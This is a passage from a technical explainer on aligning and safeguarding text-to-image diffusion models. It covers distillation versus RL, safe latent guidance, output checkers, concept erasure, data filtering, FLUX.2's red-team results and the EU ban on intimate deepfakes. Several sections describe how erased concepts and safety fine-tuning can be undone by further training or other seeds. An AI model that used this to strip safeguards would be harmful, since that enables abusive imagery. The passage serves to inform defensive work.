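A search runs on the user's own prompt, but a student has to generalize from its training prompts. Prompts on which the base model rarely succeeds are the hardest to distil. If 1% of its images for a prompt are correct, a batch of 16 contains a correct one only 15% of the time. Even a perfect picker would store a wrong image the other 85% of the time, and the student would learn from it. Discarding the wrong images leaves few training examples for these prompts.

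Training the student also locks in the choice of reward. The noise hypernetwork, for instance, was trained with one weighting of four rewards, and a user who cares more about accuracy than looks can't change it afterwards. With ReNO, the same user could change the reward weighting for a single image.

A teacher's error on one request spoils one image, but a student that learns the error can repeat it for every user. *Inference-Time Alignment of Diffusion Models via Trust-Region Iterative Twisted Sequential Monte Carlo* also identifies dependence on the teacher's quality as a weakness of distillation. For example, the noise hypernetwork's reward models process fewer than 77 tokens of a prompt, which Eyring and colleagues think limits improvement on long descriptions.

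Distilling a generator into fewer steps also changes which starting noises produce good images. For each of 100 prompts, Kim and Lee generated images from 32 noises with slow generators and their one-step versions, then compared how the noises ranked on several image measures. The rank correlation reached 0.80 for simple properties such as brightness, but in their main test it was at most 0.12 for CLIP, ImageReward and an aesthetic score. A noise that gives the fast model an unusually good image is thus hardly more likely than any other to do the same for the slow model, so a developer can't assume that a noise correction learned on the fast model will help the slow one.

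### When to distil instead of running RL

Distillation makes most sense when a service already runs the search. Best-of-16 produces one winner and 15 rejected images for every prompt, and the service can store them as training data without generating anything new. Online RL, by contrast, must generate new images from the current model throughout training. If users picked the winners, the stored choices also reflect preferences that no available reward measures. The developer can train on the winners alone or pair them with the rejected images for DPO.

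Noise hypernetworks also suit one-step generators, where Flow-GRPO has no sequence of steps to learn from. If the reward is differentiable, the hypernetwork can train directly on such a model.

RL is the better choice when a program can check the result but search seldom finds a correct image. On SANA-Sprint, ReNO raised the position score from 0.41 to 0.60, and the hypernetwork reached 0.51. Flow-GRPO, on a different base model, reached an almost perfect position score. ReNO used preference and text-matching scores as rewards, while Flow-GRPO trained on the detector check itself. But a student that copies a fixed search can't be expected to do much better than that search.

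*Test-Time Weak-to-Strong Alignment* points out that distilling a steered sampler is worthwhile for a high-volume service with one fixed reward, but the developer has to repeat the work for each new reward or model. Before distilling, the developer should have people compare the teacher's images with the base model's, because any loss in quality will carry over to every image the student generates.

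## Serving and releasing the model, and whether safety steering can be removed

A fine-tuned or distilled generator has the correction in its weights, so it works wherever the base model works. A steered generator needs special sampling code and usually a reward model as well. How much these extra requirements matter depends on where the generator runs.

| | Hosted service | App on the user's device | Openly released weights |
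|---|---|---|---|
| Who controls the sampler | The developer | The developer, through the app's code | Whoever runs the model |
| Where a steered product needs its reward model | On the developer's servers or behind an API | On the device or behind a network call | With every user who wants the steering |
| When a change reaches users | At their next request | When they install an update | When they choose to download a new version |
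| Can the developer withdraw a version? | Yes | Only where the app updates or connects | No |

A hosted service can add or remove a picker quickly. Replacing the weights is just as quick once the new model exists, and the developer can undo the change by reloading the old weights.

Memory and speed constrain steering on a user's device. kv.by's *Немецкая компания Black Forest Labs представила ИИ-модель FLUX 3 Image Klein*, a Russian-language news report, describes a 5.6-billion-parameter open model from Black Forest Labs. One version runs on graphics cards with 8 GB of memory, and an RTX 4070 generates a one-megapixel image in just under nine seconds. Generating 16 images for best-of-16 would take more than two minutes on that card. An 8-billion-parameter picker like Bhatnagar's would need another 8 GB even at one byte per parameter. Fine-tuning adds no generation time or memory once its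 weights are merged into the model.

Developers who release weights can publish a picker and steering code alongside them, but they can't make anyone use either. Black Forest Labs' *Capable, Open, and Safe* (2026) acknowledges that nobody can withdraw every copy of a model if a vulnerability turns up after release. These limits matter most when the steering is meant to prevent harmful images.

### Guidance away from unsafe content

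Steering away from unsafe images has the same mathematical form as steering towards attractive ones. If the reward is −1 for an unsafe image and 0 for any other, the tilt multiplies the odds of an unsafe image by exp(−λ). If 5% of the base model's images for a prompt are unsafe, λ = 3 reduces that share to 0.26%.

*Safe Latent Diffusion* (2022) pursues this goal with guidance instead of a reward model. The paper found that Stable Diffusion produced a significant amount of offensive or threatening content, sometimes for prompts that didn't mention any. Its method, SLD, adds a third prediction, v(unsafe), for a text that describes the unwanted content. For a velocity network, each step moves along

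v(empty) + w·[v(prompt) − v(empty) − μ·(v(unsafe) − v(empty))].

SLD sets μ separately for each number in the latent, and μ is zero where the prompt already points far enough away from the unsafe description. Suppose that for one number v(empty) is 0, v(prompt) is 1 and v(unsafe) is 0.8. With w = 7 and μ = 1, the safety term cuts the guided velocity from 7 to 1.4. If another number has the same v(empty) and v(prompt) but a v(unsafe) of −0.5, the prompt already points the opposite way, so μ is zero and the velocity stays at 7.

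In the paper's examples on Stable Diffusion, SLD suppressed inappropriate content that plain sampling produced. The paper also provides a test bed for measuring how often a generator produces such content. SLD needs no training, but it takes three model calls per step instead of the two that ordinary guidance takes. Images from most harmless prompts should change little because the safety guidance scale μ is mostly zero for them. A stronger setting also alters harmless images that resemble the unsafe description, such as medical illustrations.

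SLD can't be used unchanged on current generators with distilled guidance, because they no longer make the separate calls that its formula combines. A developer would have to adapt the method or distil the safety term too.

### Output checkers

An output checker is a classifier that examines the finished image and blocks it if it looks unsafe. It doesn't change the images it passes, so it affects ordinary use only by blocking harmless ones. When unsafe images are rare, it can block more harmless images than unsafe ones. Suppose one image in 1,000 is unsafe, and the checker catches 95% of unsafe images but also blocks 1% of safe ones. Out of a million images, it blocks 950 unsafe ones, misses 50 and blocks 9,990 harmless ones.

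If the service draws again whenever the checker blocks an image, the results follow the base model's distribution restricted to images that pass. The pass/fail tilt approaches this same distribution as λ grows. If 5% of images fail, the service needs only 1.05 draws on average to get one that passes.

A best-of-n service should run the checker on the candidates before the picker chooses among them. Best-of-n can make any kind of image up to n times as common, so with 16 candidates, a picker that happens to favour a type of unsafe image could raise that type's share of the output from 0.1% to as much as 1.6%.

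### Erasing a concept from the weights

Concept erasure, also called unlearning, tries to stop a trained model from drawing a particular thing, such as nudity or one artist's style. *eval-unlearn* (2026), a benchmark of such methods, groups them into fine-tuning, closed-form edits and inference-time interventions such as SLD.

ESD, a fine-tuning method by Gandikota and colleagues, distils negative guidance. It keeps a frozen copy of the model and trains the network's prediction for the unwanted concept c to match

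v(empty) − η·[v(c) − v(empty)],

where v comes from the frozen copy and η sets the strength. The finished model then moves away from the concept without any extra calls.

Closed-form methods change selected weight matrices in one calculation. A typical one takes a matrix W₀ that processes the prompt's embedding and looks for a new matrix W that minimizes

Σ ‖Wc − W₀c*‖² + Σ ‖Wk − W₀k‖².

The first sum gives each unwanted concept c the original output of a harmless substitute c*; for example, a painter's name might get the output for "painting". The second sum keeps the outputs for other concepts k unchanged. This is an ordinary least-squares problem with an exact solution.

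The second sum is necessary because related concepts have similar embeddings. Without it, if all embeddings have length one, the smallest change that redirects c also moves every other concept k by c·k times as much. A concept with a similarity of 0.8 to c would move 80% as far.

*Selective Fine-Tuning for Targeted and Robust Concept Unlearning* (2026) reports that models made to unlearn unsafe concepts produce worse images of harmless concepts and follow prompts about them less faithfully, yet remain vulnerable to hostile prompts. The paper attributes part of the problem to methods that choose which neurons to edit only once, even though the relevant neurons change during fine-tuning. Its own method, TRUST, edits individual neurons.

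The starting noise can also determine whether an erased concept comes back. *Weeding Out Bad Seeds* (2026) shows that a model can pass a safety benchmark with one fixed seed and still produce unsafe images from other, equally ordinary noise. Suppose a concept survives for 2% of starting noises on some prompt. A test with one seed has a 98% chance of missing it, but 1,000 requests would produce about 20 such images. The paper proposes concentrating training on the noises for which the concept still appears, whereas simply training for longer risks damaging the rest of the model.

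For these reasons, *eval-unlearn* tests all three groups of methods on the same base model, using nine metrics that cover erasure, resistance to hostile prompts, image quality and the retention of other concepts. The last two are needed to interpret a low rate of unsafe images, because a model that generated only blank images would also achieve one.

### Filtering the training data

Developers can also remove unsafe images before training. A model trained without a certain kind of image usually draws it badly, and this protection doesn't depend on a later correction. Black Forest Labs states in its *Training Data Disclosure* (June 2026) that it filters its data for harmful and illegal content.

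However, *Weeding Out Bad Seeds* warns that crude filtering of training data discards vast amounts of it, lowers general image quality, often misses some of the targeted material and may introduce new biases. Applying a new filter to an existing model means retraining it from scratch, which few developers can afford. Generators can also combine harmless concepts into a harmful image, as *Selective Fine-Tuning for Targeted and Robust Concept Unlearning* points out, so filtering out individual concepts cannot prevent every harmful output.

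### Safeguards in a current open model

FLUX.2-dev, a 32-billion-parameter generator with open weights, combines data filtering, safety fine-tuning and content filters. According to its model card, Black Forest Labs' *FLUX.2-dev*, the company filtered the pretraining data for several categories of sexual content and worked with the Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity, to remove known child sexual abuse material. It then fine-tuned the model for safety in several rounds, with outside tests between them.

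Black Forest Labs includes prompt and image filters with the download. Its licence requires users to run filters or review images by hand, and the company may contact known deployers at random to check that they do. On its hosted service, the company runs the filters itself and can ban users.

Black Forest Labs hired a testing firm, Cinder, to try to obtain sexual images of real people and child sexual abuse material from the FLUX.2 models and their competitors. The tests used about 3,800 prompts, some with uploaded photographs, and people labelled the results. Black Forest Labs reports that its safety fine-tuning removed 77 to 98% of the vulnerabilities found in earlier checkpoints. The released models had less than a tenth as many vulnerabilities as other popular open models, and further tests suggested that standard moderation could nearly eliminate the rest.

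These figures are the best available evidence that safety fine-tuning works in a released image model, but the company commissioned the tests and published only a summary. The published chart compares each model with the most vulnerable one, so it doesn't show how often an attack succeeds. The post includes general quality ratings for the released models but none from before the safety training, so it is unknown how much that training reduced image quality, if at all.

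The small, fast klein models had the fewest vulnerabilities, which suggests that distillation didn't undo the safety training. They may also be less able to carry out complicated harmful requests.

Licence terms differ within the FLUX.2 family. The licence for FLUX.2-dev requires filters, but the 4-billion-parameter klein model uses Apache 2.0, a general software licence with no such condition. On its page for the klein model, *flux.2-klein-4b*, NVIDIA advises users to add their own content filters, abuse monitoring and access controls.

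### Do the safeguards survive release?

Safety steering and output checkers implemented in code take effect only when that code runs. On a hosted service, they apply to every user because the developer runs the code, but users who download the weights decide whether to run it.

Changes to the weights are harder to undo, but further training has undone them. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026), a review of open models in general, finds that current safety fine-tuning and unlearning methods have consistently failed to withstand further training. *Projected Gradient Unlearning for Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2026) reports that erased concepts can return even after fine-tuning on unrelated data.

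Reward fine-tuning is also further training, so it could bring back an erased concept. A developer who erases a concept and then uses RL to improve text rendering should repeat the safety tests on the final model with many seeds. Steering can't bring the concept back this way because it doesn't change the weights, but the step that selects among generated images can still favour unsafe ones.

Tamper-resistant training tries to keep safeguards in place after further fine-tuning. *Projected Gradient Unlearning for Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* adds a hardening step after any erasure method. It analyses the network's activations to find the weight changes most likely to restore the erased concept's visual features, then blocks those changes with a projection. In its main illustration, fine-tuning on unrelated data brought back Van Gogh's style in the model without hardening but not in the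 hardened one. This shows resistance to accidental loss, which is easier to achieve than resistance to a determined attempt to bring a concept back. *GIFT* (2025) aims to "immunize" a diffusion model against malicious fine-tuning while keeping its ability to draw safe concepts.

Resistance to retraining also conflicts with a main reason for releasing weights, which is to let others adapt the model. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* stresses that researchers will have to balance removing harmful abilities against preserving useful ones. A convincing test would therefore try many kinds of further training and measure how well the protected model still learns harmless subjects.

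Black Forest Labs says its evaluation of FLUX.2 could not directly measure resistance to modification, so its published tests don't settle whether the safeguards can be removed. The company expects the safeguards to increase the expertise, data and computation needed for misuse. It also relies on websites that host models to remove harmful modified versions.

### The EU ban on intimate imagery

European Union law now requires some of these safeguards in generators sold there. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) added two prohibitions to the AI Act, and both have applied since 2 December 2026. The first covers AI systems that produce realistic images, video or audio of an identifiable person's intimate parts, or of that person in sexually explicit activity, without their explicit consent. The second covers systems that produce child sexual abuse material, with an exception for lawful work such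 as criminal investigations and safety testing.

A general-purpose generator isn't illegal just because it could produce such material. Companies may not put a system on the EU market in two cases:

- The system's intended purpose is to produce the material.
- The material is a reasonably foreseeable and reproducible result "without requiring significant technical modification", and the system lacks adequate safeguards to prevent it and to correct reported misuse.

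The regulation's examples of safeguards include data cleaning, refusal training, prompt and output filters, usage restrictions and abuse detection. Safeguards must match the state of the art and demonstrably prevent the material or sufficiently reduce its likelihood, so a provider needs test results. *AI Act Prohibitions And Marking Deadline* (2026), by the Irish law firm William Fry, infers that a provider relying on contract terms alone would struggle to show that its safeguards are adequate. A licence that tells users to run filters is therefore probably not enough by itself.

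A provider's obligations also depend on how it distributes the system. A company that keeps control through a website or platform may have to track and report misuse. After someone gets around a safeguard, the provider must take corrective measures that are reasonable for how it distributed the system, and the regulation specifically mentions open-source releases.

The new provisions don't specify whether further training counts as a "significant technical modification". If it does, safeguards in released weights might not have to withstand retraining, but a filter that users can leave out would protect a provider less. The European Commission's *EU ban on AI ‘nudification' apps starts to apply* announces draft guidelines on the bans, open for comment until 8 January 2027.

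Businesses that use a generator break the ban only if they use it to create the prohibited material. William Fry notes that the AI Act's duties for users exclude purely personal activity, so mainly national criminal law applies to private individuals. Companies can be fined up to €35 million or 7% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For small and medium-sized firms, the limit is the lower of the two.

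A transition period for marking ended on the same date, so providers of older image generators now also have to mark their output as artificial in a machine-readable form. FLUX.2-dev's sampling code includes an example watermark, but like any safeguard in code, it affects only images made by people who run it.

National authorities and the Commission's AI Office enforce the bans. On the day they took effect, the European Commission asked Google, Apple and Meta how they keep "nudification" apps off their services. A German think tank found that nine of the ten most popular undressing websites in the EU were still accessible that day, according to UA.News' *EU ban on sexualized deepfakes takes effect*, which relays a Politico report. Austria, Belgium and Croatia had not yet appointed the regulators meant to act against such sites.
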